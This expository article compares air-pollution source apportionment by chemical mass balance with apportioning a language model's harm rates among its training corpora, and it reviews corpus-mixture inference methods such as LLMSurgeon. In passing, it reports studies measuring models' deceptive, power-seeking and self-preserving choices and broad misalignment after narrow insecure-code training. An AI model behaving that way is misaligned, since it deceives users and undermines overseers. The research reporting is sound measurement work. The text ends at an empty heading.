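# Apportioning a language model's harmful tendencies among its training corpora

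## Training corpora, harmful tendencies and the idea of a source share

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one fragment at a time. It learns to do this from very large amounts of existing writing, which developers gather from sources such as web crawls, code collections, scientific papers and forum archives. A model may also behave harmfully, for example by producing abuse, explaining how to make a weapon, or deceiving when a situation rewards it. Developers, auditors and critics ask how much of this behaviour comes from each corpus, meaning each named body of training text. Air-pollution scientists have worked for about fifty years on a similar question, how much of the pollution in the air comes from each source. In the comparison between the two fields, a corpus corresponds to a pollution source.

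### Training on a weighted mixture

Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the longest stage, used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as the phase between pretraining and post-training, used 100 billion tokens, with a much higher proportion of mathematics, code and question-answering. A short extra stage trained the model to handle long documents. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. The model first learned to imitate example conversations, then learned to prefer the better of two answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and training makes the rewarded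 ones more likely.

At each stage, someone decides how much weight to give each corpus. The table compares the text that Ettinger and colleagues had available for pretraining with the text they used.

| Corpus | Share of the available text | Mixture weight in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Science PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Stack-Edu (program code) | 1.5% | 6.89% |
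| FineMath (mathematical web pages) | 0.4% | 2.56% |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The mixture weight of a corpus is the fraction of training tokens drawn from it. It is a choice and not a fact about how much text exists: the code collection has over four times the weight its size would give it, because the model saw it about three times over. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) write a mixture of n corpora as a list of weights, none of them negative, with

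w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

If Pᵢ is the distribution of text in corpus i, the model trains on the weighted average w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ. The model's behaviour may not average in the same way, because the text affects behaviour only through training. A model trained on half of one corpus and half of another won't necessarily behave like the average of two models, each trained on one of the corpora.

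A single list of weights also doesn't fully describe a real mixture, because the weights can change during training. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, describes a schedule that adjusts the weights at every training step and eventually covers 57 datasets, so any one figure for a corpus is an average over the run. Weights can also differ between stages. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up only 22.5% of Olmo 3's midtraining text but about 75% of its pretraining and midtraining text combined, because midtraining is so short. An overall weight therefore doesn't show when the model was trained on a corpus, and timing can matter a good deal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic stories of well-behaved AI systems to the training text and got most of the benefit when they added them only in the last tenth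 of the run.

The boundaries between corpora also depend partly on bookkeeping. FineMath has its own row in the table, but its pages come from Common Crawl. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, divides the pretraining mixture into broad categories (35.0% English web, 35.5% code, 23.9% science and mathematics, and two smaller groups). A share calculated for "code" in that scheme would not show the share of any particular code archive.

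### Harmful tendencies as measured quantities

Researchers measure a harmful tendency by giving a model a fixed set of test prompts and calculating the harm rate, the fraction of prompts on which the model shows a specified harmful behaviour. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of safety tests for small models, uses nearly the same measure but calls it the harmful-completion rate and counts ambiguous responses separately.

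Reflection's test of its Beam model shows how much goes into measuring a harm rate. People wrote 100 conversations for each of 15 categories of harm, about half of them attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A second language model, acting as judge, sorted each response into types such as answered, refused, or redirected to something helpful and safe. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, giving a harm rate of 11.1%. The scoring rule is deliberately strict and counts a response as a failure even if it withholds the dangerous details or only asks for clarification. Human annotators and the judge disagreed on 8.5% of a validation sample, which is not small compared with the 11.1% harm rate. The choice of prompts matters as much as the judge. The harm rate was 5.3% for clearly harmful requests and 16.6% for requests with ambiguous intent or a harmless-looking frame.

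Harmfulness has no common unit, unlike air pollution, which can be measured as the mass of particles in a cubic metre of air. The term covers at least three kinds of behaviour, which researchers measure in different ways. The first is toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful language, which a model may write without being asked. The second is compliance with dangerous requests, which most of the Beam test measures. The third is making deceptive, power-seeking or self-preserving choices. To test for these, Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and recorded how often a model picked the misaligned one. Their baseline model, which had no post-training, did so 45% of the time on questions drawn from articles about AI safety. This figure cannot be compared with Beam's 11.1%, because a model with no leaning either way would score 50% on a two-option test.

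The behaviours also vary partly independently across models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying traits that would account for the differences between models. A single "safety" trait explained 47% of the variance. Three traits explained 77%, and two of them, strictness in refusing and truthfulness, were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Do-Not-Answer was built to test refusals but grouped with the truthfulness test, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to the trait it measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because their makers meant different things by the concept. *Safety, or Just Capability?*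 (2026) reports that in tests of AI agents, which act through software tools, a model near the top of one safety ranking can be near the bottom of another.

The tendencies are still not independent. Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained a model further on one narrow task, writing insecure code, and it showed a broad range of harmful behaviour unrelated to coding (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). One body of text can therefore change several harm rates at once, and may change them by different amounts, so a corpus has a separate share for each rate. Its share of harm overall is defined only once someone has decided how to weigh the harms against one another. Beam's overall figure already reflects such a decision, because it is a plain average that counts reciting copyrighted text as much as helping with a biological weapon.

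### The pollution question

An air-monitoring station pumps air through a filter that collects fine particles, and a laboratory weighs them and analyses their composition. The authorities want to know how much of the mass came from traffic, how much from road dust and how much from wood smoke, because they have to act against specific sources when pollution exceeds a legal limit. Nothing marks where an individual particle came from, but each kind of source emits a characteristic blend of chemicals, called its source profile, so the composition of the sample holds clues to its origin.

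Source apportionment divides the pollution at a place among its sources, and a receptor model does this by working backwards from measurements at the point of arrival. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distributes software for one of the best-known receptor models, chemical mass balance. According to the EPA's page *Chemical Mass Balance (CMB) Model*, the software takes profiles of the sources that might be involved and analysed samples from a single site. It then solves for the amounts from each source that would best reproduce the sample. Regulators use these methods, and the EPA has approved numerous state air-quality plans that include an apportionment.

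The comparison with language models is attractive because corpora also have characteristic patterns of vocabulary, format and subject that might serve as profiles. Its weakness is that the filter holds material from the sources, while a harm rate is a count of behaviours and contains no forum text or web text to separate out.

### Exposure share, contribution and impact

A corpus's "share" can refer to three different quantities, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Suppose a model trained partly on a forum archive gives harmful responses to 200 of 1,000 test prompts, a harm rate of 20%.

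The archive supplied 2% of the training tokens. This is its exposure share, the proportion of the training text that comes from or resembles the corpus. One can also define an exposure share for the text a model writes, which is more like the particles on the filter. Neither version measures harm, and a small corpus may be more harmful than a large one.

Suppose next that an analyst uses some rule to divide the harm rate among all the corpora, and the rule assigns the archive 2 of the 20 percentage points, or 10% of the harm. These 2 points are the archive's contribution. A corpus's contribution is the part of the present harm rate that a rule assigns to it, when the rule makes the parts for all the corpora add up to the total. Making the parts add up forces the analyst into choices that the data do not determine. For example, in the two-option test of Tice and colleagues, a model that had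 learned nothing would still choose the misaligned action half the time. The analyst must either set that half aside as background or divide it among corpora that did not cause it.

Now the developers delete the archive, retrain the model from scratch and test it again. The harm rate is still 20%, so the impact of removing the archive is zero. Impact here means the change in the harm rate when developers remove, reduce or add a corpus in a stated way and retrain.

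The web crawl in the same mixture might contain enough quarrels like the forum's to teach the model the same habits without the forum. A rule that credits every training document resembling a harmful response will still correctly credit the forum's documents, because they resemble it. But a reader who saw 10% of the harm attributed to 2% of the text would probably have called the archive five times as harmful as its size suggests and deleted it, which would not have reduced the harm.

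The definition of impact includes the words "in a stated way" because the impact of removing a corpus can depend on what replaces it. When developers take a corpus out and keep the length of training fixed, other text has to fill the gap. Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI, 9.3% of their pretraining data, and filled the gap by drawing again from the remaining documents. If they had used new text, they would have measured the impact of a different change. Air pollution doesn't have this complication, since shutting a power station does not make the city's cars emit more.

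The terms contribution and impact come from air-quality research. Clappier, Belis and colleagues (2017), in *Source apportionment and sensitivity analysis*, use them for the results of two families of methods and show that they agree when pollution rises in proportion to each source's emissions, independently of the others. They differ when sources interact, for example when gases from farms and from heating combine into particles that neither would have formed alone. For corpora, they can differ even under strict proportionality, because replacing a corpus with text that is equally harmful per token has no impact, although the corpus's contribution may be large.

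### Who asks, and what they need to know

Developers choosing data need to know impacts, because they are choosing between training runs. They already compare runs in this way to improve capabilities. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture weights would give the best scores, and Reflection tested every change to Beam's pretraining mixture on a series of smaller models first. Those experiments optimised prediction and skill, but the same designs could measure a harm rate, provided that the small models are capable enough to show the harmful behaviour.

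Outside auditors are in a harder position. The auditor that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider can send prompts to a model and read the replies but cannot inspect its internals. This is enough to measure a harm rate, and it may allow an estimate of how much of the model's writing resembles a given corpus. An exposure share of this kind would help the auditor check a developer's account of its training data, but not show that a corpus made the model dangerous. To show that, the auditor must measure the corpus's impact, which requires the training data and the money to retrain the model. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of processor time, or about $40,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. At the same rate, the larger Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million.

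Regulators, litigants, journalists and others assigning blame usually want a contribution, because dividing blame among several parties requires parts that add up to the whole. Impacts generally do not add up this way. If two corpora each teach the same harmful habit, removing either one alone may change nothing, and then neither would be assigned any blame. But a contribution depends on the rule used to calculate it, so whoever presents one in a dispute should expect to defend that rule. If the charge is instead that the harm would not have happened without a particular corpus, the relevant quantity is that corpus's impact, and the forum archive in the example would not be to blame.

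Air-quality planners have not always kept these uses separate. Clappier and colleagues observe that planners often choose which sectors' emissions to cut by looking at contributions, and that analysts often derive contributions from methods designed to measure impacts. They advise finding out how far the system departs from proportionality before doing either.

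## How chemical mass balance works back from a sample to its sources

Chemical mass balance (CMB) uses the profiles of a sample's possible sources to set up equations, then solves them for how much each source contributed to the sample. With two sources, the equations can be solved by hand. Most of the difficulties come from errors in the profiles and sources missing from the list.

### One equation for each chemical

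Marmur, Unal and colleagues (2005), in *Optimization-Based Source Apportionment of PM2.5 Incorporating Gas-to-Particle Ratios*, apportioned fine particles in Atlanta and give the equation in its usual form. For each chemical species i, meaning an element or compound that the laboratory measures,

Cᵢ = Σⱼ FᵢⱼSⱼ + eᵢ.

Cᵢ is the concentration of species i in the sampled air, in micrograms per cubic metre. Fᵢⱼ is the fraction of source j's emissions that consists of species i, so the F values for one source make up its profile. Sⱼ is the unknown, the total mass that source j contributed, also in micrograms per cubic metre. The error, eᵢ, is the part of the measurement that the sources do not account for.

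Suppose that a sample contains only road dust and vehicle exhaust, and that the laboratory measures silicon and carbon.

| Species | Fraction of dust | Fraction of exhaust | Amount in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 25% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Carbon | 5% | 80% | 8.5 |

Writing D for the dust and E for the exhaust, and ignoring error, the two equations are

2.6 = 0.25D + 0.01E

8.5 = 0.05D + 0.80E.

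The silicon equation gives D = 10.4 − 0.04E. Substituting this into the carbon equation gives 0.798E = 7.98, so the exhaust and the dust each contributed 10 micrograms per cubic metre.

The contributions add up to 20 micrograms, although the silicon and carbon together weigh 11.1, because each profile gives a species as a fraction of everything the source emits. The contributions therefore include material the laboratory did not measure, such as the oxygen in the dust. The profiles here are invented but realistic. Marmur and colleagues used a soil-dust profile with 5% carbon and a petrol-exhaust profile with 78%.

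### From single tracers to effective variance

Watson, Chow and Fujita (2004), in *Protocol for Applying and Validating the CMB Model for PM2.5 and VOC*, their guide for the EPA, describe how methods for solving these equations developed. The earliest applications, in 1971 and 1972, relied on tracers, species that supposedly come from only one source, though Watson and colleagues write that tracers do not exist in practice. With a perfect tracer, a source's contribution is the tracer's concentration divided by its fraction in the source's profile: Sⱼ = Cᵢ/Fᵢⱼ. In the example, using silicon as the tracer for dust gives 2.6/0.25 = 10.4, and using carbon as the tracer for exhaust gives 8.5/0.80 = 10.6. Both results are too high because each source also emits a little of the other's tracer.

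In 1973 Sheldon Friedlander introduced a solution that could use more species than there were sources. In that case no set of contributions will usually satisfy every equation exactly, so the analyst looks for the set that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (Cᵢ − Σⱼ FᵢⱼSⱼ)² / σ(Cᵢ)²

Here σ(Cᵢ) is the standard error of the measurement of species i. Dividing by its square gives more influence to species that are measured more precisely. This method, ordinary weighted least squares, does not need a unique species for each source, and it provides a standard error for each contribution. But it treats the profiles as exact, although they are usually much less certain than the measurements. A laboratory typically measures a species to within 5% to 20%. The profile that Marmur and colleagues used for coal-fired power stations is 29% sulphate, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage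 points.

Effective-variance least squares adds the profile error to the denominator. Watson, Cooper and Huntzicker (1984), in *The effective variance weighting for least squares calculations*, published the method, which minimises

χ² = Σᵢ (Cᵢ − Σⱼ FᵢⱼSⱼ)² / [σ(Cᵢ)² + Σⱼ σ(Fᵢⱼ)²Sⱼ²],

where σ(Fᵢⱼ) is the standard error of species i's fraction in the profile of source j. The multiplication by Sⱼ is important. If a profile is wrong by one percentage point, the predicted concentration is wrong by 0.1 when the source contributed 10 micrograms, but only by 0.01 when it contributed 1. So an uncertain profile reduces a species' influence only to the extent that the source is present in the sample.

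Because the weights now depend on the unknown contributions, the program has to solve for the contributions in rounds. It starts by setting every contribution to zero, which makes the first round identical to Friedlander's method. It then recalculates the weights from the result and solves again, repeating until no contribution changes by more than 1%.

To see the effect, suppose the example includes a third species, aluminium, which makes up 8% of dust and is absent from exhaust. Ten micrograms of dust should then supply 0.8 micrograms of aluminium, but the laboratory measures 0.9. If the measurement errors are 0.1 micrograms for silicon, 0.4 for carbon and 0.05 for aluminium, Friedlander's method estimates 10.4 micrograms of dust, a compromise between the silicon and aluminium measurements. Now suppose the dust profile has a standard error of one percentage point for silicon and two for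 aluminium, and the other fractions are exact. The effective-variance method gives aluminium much less weight and estimates 10.1 micrograms.

Gertler (2005), in *Chemical Mass Balance Application*, compares the effective variance formula with an earlier one by Britt and Luecke, which adjusts the profiles as well as the contributions to find the best fit. Britt and Luecke's method is more exact but less practical, and the EPA's software uses effective variance by default.

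The first interactive CMB program dates from 1978 and ran on a minicomputer with 64 kilobytes of memory. Researchers used it in Portland, Oregon, in the first study to identify home wood burning as a major source of particles in an American city. Gertler lists Oregon's emission standard for wood stoves among the results of such work.

### What the method assumes

CMB rests on six assumptions:

1. The composition of each source's emissions stays constant while researchers sample the sources and the air.
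2. The species do not react with one another, so the amounts from different sources simply add up.
3. The analyst has identified every source that could contribute significantly, and has a profile for it.
4. The profiles are linearly independent, meaning that no combination of the other profiles reproduces any one of them.
5. There are no more sources than species.
6. The measurement errors are random, uncorrelated and normally distributed.

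According to Watson and colleagues, no real application fully meets these conditions, but the method still works under moderate departures, though its estimates become less certain. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers invent the true contributions, add errors to the data and check whether CMB recovers them. Javitz and colleagues did this in 1988 for a city with four types of source and 17 measured species. The method recovered the contributions to within about 30%, even when the fractions in the profiles varied by 50%. In a more complex city with ten sources, it did much worse on three with similar profiles.

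Random errors in a profile matter less when there are many more species than sources, because errors in different species partly cancel. An error that pushes every fraction in a profile the same way is more dangerous, because it does not cancel and makes the estimated contribution wrong in proportion.

The second assumption fails for some common particles. Ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate form in the air from gases, so no emission profile shows them in the form that reaches the filter. Analysts usually treat each compound as a source whose profile contains only that compound. CMB can then estimate how much of the compound is in the sample, but it does not assign that amount to the farms, vehicles or power stations that released the gases.

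### Missing and surplus sources

Whether the third assumption holds depends on what the analyst already knows about the area. Watson tested it in 1979 by simulating samples with four to eight sources and solving the equations for only four. The missing sources caused little error if the analyst also left their main species out of the calculation. Otherwise, CMB assigned those species to whichever listed sources resembled the missing ones, and overestimated how much those listed sources contributed.

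This can happen without any visible misfit. Suppose the air in the two-source example also contains 5 micrograms of wood smoke, which is 80% carbon and has no silicon. The carbon in the sample rises from 8.5 to 12.5 micrograms. An analyst who lists only dust and exhaust will calculate 9.8 micrograms of dust and 15.0 of exhaust, counting nearly all the smoke as exhaust, and both equations will fit perfectly. Measuring potassium would reveal the problem, because it makes up 5.7% of the wood-smoke profile that Marmur and colleagues used, and dust and exhaust probably would not account for all the potassium in the sample.

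Analysts look for missing sources by comparing the calculated and measured amounts of each species. Watson and colleagues advise that the ratio of calculated to measured should lie between 0.5 and 2.0, and that the contributions should total within 20% of the measured mass. In the 1979 simulations, leaving out sources often pushed the ratios outside that range and left the total far too low. The wood-smoke example would still pass the total-mass test, however, because 24.8 of the 25 micrograms have been assigned to some source. Good estimates can also fail the test. Schauer, Kenski and Willis (2005), in *Peer Review of the Chemical Mass Balance Model (EPA-CMB8.2) and Documentation*, point out that if the missing sources emit none of the species in the calculation, the estimates for the listed sources can be exact even though the total is too low.

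Listing too many sources is usually less harmful. In the simulations, sources that were not present received contributions smaller than their standard errors, as long as their profiles were distinct from the others. Extra sources also made the standard errors smaller, so small standard errors are not evidence that the list is right.

### A winter morning near Denver

Watson and colleagues illustrate the method with a six-hour sample from Welby, north of Denver, taken on the morning of 17 January 1997. The sample had the highest concentration of fine particles in the study. They fitted 11 profiles to 83 species, including many organic compounds that help distinguish one kind of smoke or exhaust from another.

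| Source or compound | Contribution (micrograms per cubic metre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| Diesel exhaust | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Ammonium sulphate | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Petrol vehicles emitting visible smoke | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Road dust | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Petrol vehicles, cold start | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Wood stoves, hardwood | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Meat cooking | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Petrol vehicles, warmed up | 0.9 | 0.4 |
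| Fireplaces, softwood | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Coal-fired power stations | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| **Total explained** | **49.8** | |
| **Measured** | **53.1** | **2.7** |

The contributions account for 94% of the measured mass. R², the share of the variation among species that the fit explains, is 0.92, above the target minimum of 0.8. χ², divided by the difference between the number of species and the number of sources, is 0.61, well below the limit of 4. This low value may not mean the fit is good, because large profile errors also make χ² small.

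The individual estimates are much weaker than the overall fit. Only five of the eleven exceed twice their standard error, the protocol's usual threshold for concluding that a source contributed at all. Two of those five are ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate, so 41% of the explained mass is attributed to compounds rather than to emitters.

The estimate for coal-fired power stations is below zero, which is physically impossible. Least squares allows this because it doesn't require contributions to be positive. With a standard error of 1.2, the estimate is consistent with the sample containing few or no coal particles. The software can delete negative sources automatically, but Watson and colleagues recommend removing them by hand, because a negative value may mean that two profiles are too similar to separate. Schauer and colleagues add that deleting a source while keeping its tracers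 in the calculation can leave the list of sources for those tracers incomplete.

Watson and colleagues also repeated the Welby calculation with different inputs, this time dividing up the 21.6 micrograms of carbon in the sample. Wood stoves accounted for 5.7% to 21.7% of the carbon, depending on which wood-stove profile they used. R² stayed between 0.92 and 0.94, so the fit gave little help in choosing between the profiles, which required knowing what people were burning and how.

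Removing the organic compounds from the calculation had a more drastic effect, making the exhaust, wood-smoke and cooking profiles too similar to tell apart. The program assigned −74 micrograms of carbon to diesel and +224 to softwood fireplaces. Yet the fit statistics were the best in any of the Welby tests, with R² rising to 1.00 and χ² falling to 0.04. A good fit shows that the chosen sources can reproduce the sample, but many other divisions may fit just as well.

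CMB results can still cast doubt on other evidence. Averaged over the winter at Welby, CMB attributed 28% of the fine particles to petrol vehicles and 10% to diesel, whereas an emissions inventory for the Denver area had put diesel exhaust at about four times petrol exhaust. The disagreement was informative because the inventory was based on estimates of what each source emitted, while CMB used measurements of what reached the filter, but it did not show which was wrong. Watson and colleagues called for further investigation.

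### From explaining a sample to forecasting a cut

CMB explains existing observations. Watson and colleagues warn that it "does not predict the future", so planners need a further assumption to estimate the effect of cutting emissions. They usually assume proportional rollback, which means that a source's contribution falls by the same percentage as its emissions. In the two-source example, halving the dust emissions would reduce the dust from 10 micrograms to 5, and the total from 20 to 15. The equivalent for a language model would be to assume that halving a corpus's mixture weight halves its contribution to the harm rate and leaves the other contributions unchanged. An apportionment cannot test that assumption, because it describes only the present mixture.

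Rollback is older than its use with CMB. In its simplest form it treats all emissions together, and assumes that pollution above the background level is proportional to their total. If the present concentration is C, the background is B and the legal limit is L, emissions must fall by the fraction

(C − L) / (C − B).

If the concentration is 20, the limit is 15 and there is no background, an equal cut to all emissions would have to be 25%. An apportionment lets planners do this calculation for one category at a time, starting with the largest contributors. In this example, halving the dust alone would reach the limit. Watson and colleagues note that many consider the category-by-category approach more accurate, because inventories are more reliable for comparing emitters within a category than for comparing categories.

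Proportionality is most plausible for averages over a whole urban area and a long period. It ignores how the weather carries pollution from a source to the monitor, so a single morning at Welby would be a poor basis for a forecast. It also needs adjusting for particles that form in the air. Ammonium nitrate forms from ammonia and nitric acid, and whichever is in short supply limits how much can form. If ammonia is plentiful, a modest cut in ammonia emissions may hardly reduce the ammonium nitrate. Planners must therefore find out which gas is limiting before they apply the rollback to ammonium nitrate, and CMB does not provide that information.

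## Recovering a model's corpus mix from the text it writes

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weight of each corpus in a model's training mixture from text the model writes, so an auditor can use the method without seeing the training data. It is the closest counterpart of chemical mass balance (CMB) for language models, because it takes the profiles of the corpora as known and solves linear equations for the weights. It works fairly well for the largest corpora and badly for small ones. It cannot apportion harm, because harmful output need not resemble the text that caused it.

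### From generated text to corpus weights

Luo and colleagues first train a classifier, a small model that reads a text and gives a probability for each corpus the text might have come from. They train it on 5,000 documents per corpus. Because corpora resemble one another, the classifier makes mistakes, so Luo and colleagues measure its errors on further documents whose origin they know. The results form a confusion matrix, C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the average probability that the classifier gives to corpus j when a text really comes from corpus i. Each row of the matrix is the profile of one corpus. (In the CMB equations, C stood for a concentration.)

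Next, they have the audited model write many texts in response to neutral prompts, which avoid steering it towards a subject or style. They run the classifier on each text and average the probabilities for each corpus j to get p̄ⱼ.

The last step is to solve for the weights. If a fraction πᵢ of the model's text resembles corpus i, the averages should be

p̄ⱼ = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼπᵢ, or in matrix notation p̄ = Cᵀπ.

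LLMSurgeon finds the weights that make

Σⱼ (p̄ⱼ − Σᵢ Cᵢⱼπᵢ)²

as small as possible, while keeping every weight at zero or above and their sum at one. Mathematicians call the set of weights that meet these two conditions the simplex.

Suppose there are only two corpora, web pages and code. The classifier gives "web" an average probability of 90% on known web pages and 20% on known code. On the model's own text, the average is 76%. If π is the true web weight, then 0.76 = 0.90π + 0.20(1 − π), so π = 0.80. The raw average is four points too low because the classifier assigns eight points of web text to code and only four points of code to web.

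| Chemical mass balance | LLMSurgeon |
|---|---|
| Source, such as road dust | Corpus, such as a code collection |
| Chemical species | Label that the classifier can give |
| Source profile | Row of the confusion matrix |
| Particles on the filter | Text that the model writes |
| Concentration of each species | Average probability of each label |
| Contribution, in micrograms | Weight, between 0 and 1 |

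CMB and LLMSurgeon differ in two ways that affect how far an analyst can trust the answer. CMB gives more influence to species with small errors, whereas LLMSurgeon treats all labels alike. CMB can also produce a negative contribution when two profiles are too similar, which warns the analyst of the problem. LLMSurgeon rules out negative weights, so an analyst using it doesn't get this warning.

### How close the estimates come

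Luo and colleagues tested the method on models whose developers have published their mixtures. Their main score, overlap accuracy, is 100% minus the share of the weight that the estimate puts in the wrong place:

1 − ½ Σᵢ |αᵢ − π̂ᵢ|,

where αᵢ is the true mixture weight and π̂ᵢ the estimate. If the true mixture is 80% web and 20% code, an estimate of 70% and 30% scores 90%.

A high score is easy to get when one corpus dominates. The table therefore compares LLMSurgeon with two guesses that don't use the model's text. One gives every corpus an equal share, and the other gives everything to the largest corpus, which is always web text.

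| Model | Number of corpora | LLMSurgeon | Equal shares | All web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6 | 95.1% | 35.1% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 35.6% | 81.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 6 | 94.3% | 35.1% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-2 | 6 | 89.2% | 21.2% | 95.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 6 | 86.4% | 39.8% | 76.9% |
| Amber-13B | 6 | 78.9% | 41.5% | 68.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 17 | 63.2% | 52.3% | 34.1% |
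| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 17 | 61.9% | 52.3% | 34.1% |

With six broad corpora, LLMSurgeon usually scores higher than guessing equal shares or guessing "all web", though "all web" scores higher on OLMo-2. With 17 corpora, LLMSurgeon is only 10 to 14 points ahead of equal shares. Its score falls to 30.4% on StarCoder, a code model whose corpora are 87 programming languages, many of them hard to tell apart.

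Assuming that Olmo 3 had the same mixture as OLMo-1B, an earlier model in the same family, would have scored 87.6%, slightly more than LLMSurgeon. Developers' mixtures tend to be alike, so an auditor can already infer a good deal about an unpublished mixture from published ones.

Unusual mixtures are a better test. Luo and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2, a small, older model, on their own mixtures of seven corpora. LLMSurgeon scored 87.5% when web text made up three-quarters of the mixture. It scored 75.6% on a balanced mixture, where guessing equal shares would have scored 82.9%. It did worst on the mixture an auditor would have been least likely to guess, which was 70% books. It scored 50.2% on that mixture, where assigning everything to books would have scored 70%.

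Luo and colleagues also compare LLMSurgeon with 11 methods adapted mainly from membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. None of these reached 50% on any of the models with six corpora. This is weaker evidence for LLMSurgeon than it looks, because the adapted methods take 5,000 documents from each corpus and count how many seem to have been in the training data. If the developers used every corpus in full, a perfect test would flag all 5,000 from each and give equal shares, whatever the mixture weights. Many of the scores are almost exactly what equal shares would produce. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are not like-for-like competitors.

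### Small corpora

Overlap accuracy depends mostly on the large corpora, but a small corpus may matter more for harm. Estimates of a small corpus's weight are often too high by many times the true weight, or are zero.

| Model | Corpus | True weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Stack Exchange | 2.90% | 0.08% |
| OLMo-1B | Wikipedia | 0.10% | 2.04% |
| LLaMA-7B | arXiv | 2.49% | 0.07% |
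| Olmo 3 | Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |
| Pythia-2.8B | NIH ExPorter (research grants) | 0.35% | 5.96% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Enron emails | 0.17% | 2.27% |

Stack Exchange is a group of question-and-answer forums, so its row is the nearest real case to the hypothetical forum archive that supplied 2% of a model's training text. LLMSurgeon estimated Stack Exchange's weight at about one thirty-sixth of the true value, yet the score for OLMo-1B was still 94.5%. An auditor could not have told from that score that the forums were almost missing from the estimate.

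### Sensitivity to the classifier and the prompts

The correction for confusion, which makes the method resemble CMB, adds little to the scores. On LLaMA-7B, averaging the classifier's probabilities alone scores 93.4%, and solving the equations raises this to 95.1%. The gain on the other models is between one and four points. The classifier and its training data matter more. Replacing the pretrained language model that Luo and colleagues use with a simple neural network lowers the LLaMA-7B score to 83.0%, and training on 100 documents per corpus instead of 5,000 lowers it to 85.8%.

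In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) had already estimated mixtures without any correction. They prompted two models with a single random token, collected 2,048 texts from each, and counted how many their classifier assigned to each corpus. The resulting shares were close to the true weights for most corpora. One of the models had not trained on arXiv or Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost none of that model's text to either.

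The choice of prompts has the largest effect on the score. On OLMo-1B, neutral prompts score 94.5%, while prompts for explanatory writing and prompts about coding each score 22.7%. On Amber, the explanatory prompts score 91.5% and the neutral ones 78.9%. Luo and colleagues adopted neutral prompts because they did best on four of the five models in this comparison. An auditor of a closed model doesn't know the true mixture, so can't use it to choose prompts. The Olmo 3 score is therefore the most realistic, because Luo and colleagues fixed all their settings on earlier OLMo models before testing Olmo 3.

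### How much of one dataset a developer used

Data owners often ask a narrower question, namely how much of their own dataset went into a model. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *How Much of My Dataset Did You Use?*, answer it by correcting membership tests in much the same way as LLMSurgeon corrects its classifier. They run a membership test on every document in the dataset and calculate

(fraction flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

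The true-positive rate is the fraction of training documents the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction it flags of documents the model never saw. If these rates are 90% and 20%, and the test flags 76% of the dataset, the estimated share of the dataset used in training is (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 80%. This is the same calculation as in the web-and-code example, with "used" and "unused" in place of the two corpora.

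To measure the two rates, Tong and colleagues train at least one reference model on a random half of the dataset. They therefore need the dataset and knowledge of how the developer trained the model, neither of which LLMSurgeon requires, but their method provides a confidence interval. In tests on image classifiers, their 95% intervals contained the true proportion more than 90% of the time and were about ten percentage points wide. The estimates were less accurate for text. They trained GPT-2 further on varying proportions of 50 books published in 2023, and when they had used none of the books, the estimate was wrong by 17 points on average, compared with 34 without the correction.

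In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) remove the need for reference models. They generate synthetic examples that the model cannot have seen and use them to estimate what the membership signals look like for unused data. They test the method on image generators.

These methods estimate how much of a corpus was used in training, whereas LLMSurgeon estimates the corpus's share of the training data. If a developer used an entire forum archive and it made up 2% of the training tokens, the correct answer is 100% for Tong and colleagues and 2% for LLMSurgeon. An owner claiming infringement may need the first figure, but can calculate the second from it only if they also know the size of the archive and the length of the training run.

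Chen and colleagues describe two other ways to infer a hidden mixture. The first examines the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and needs only a small sample from each candidate corpus. It recovers the mixture that developers used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the one they used to train the model. The second combines the text a model generates with equations that relate mixture weights to performance.

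### The assumptions of CMB applied to text

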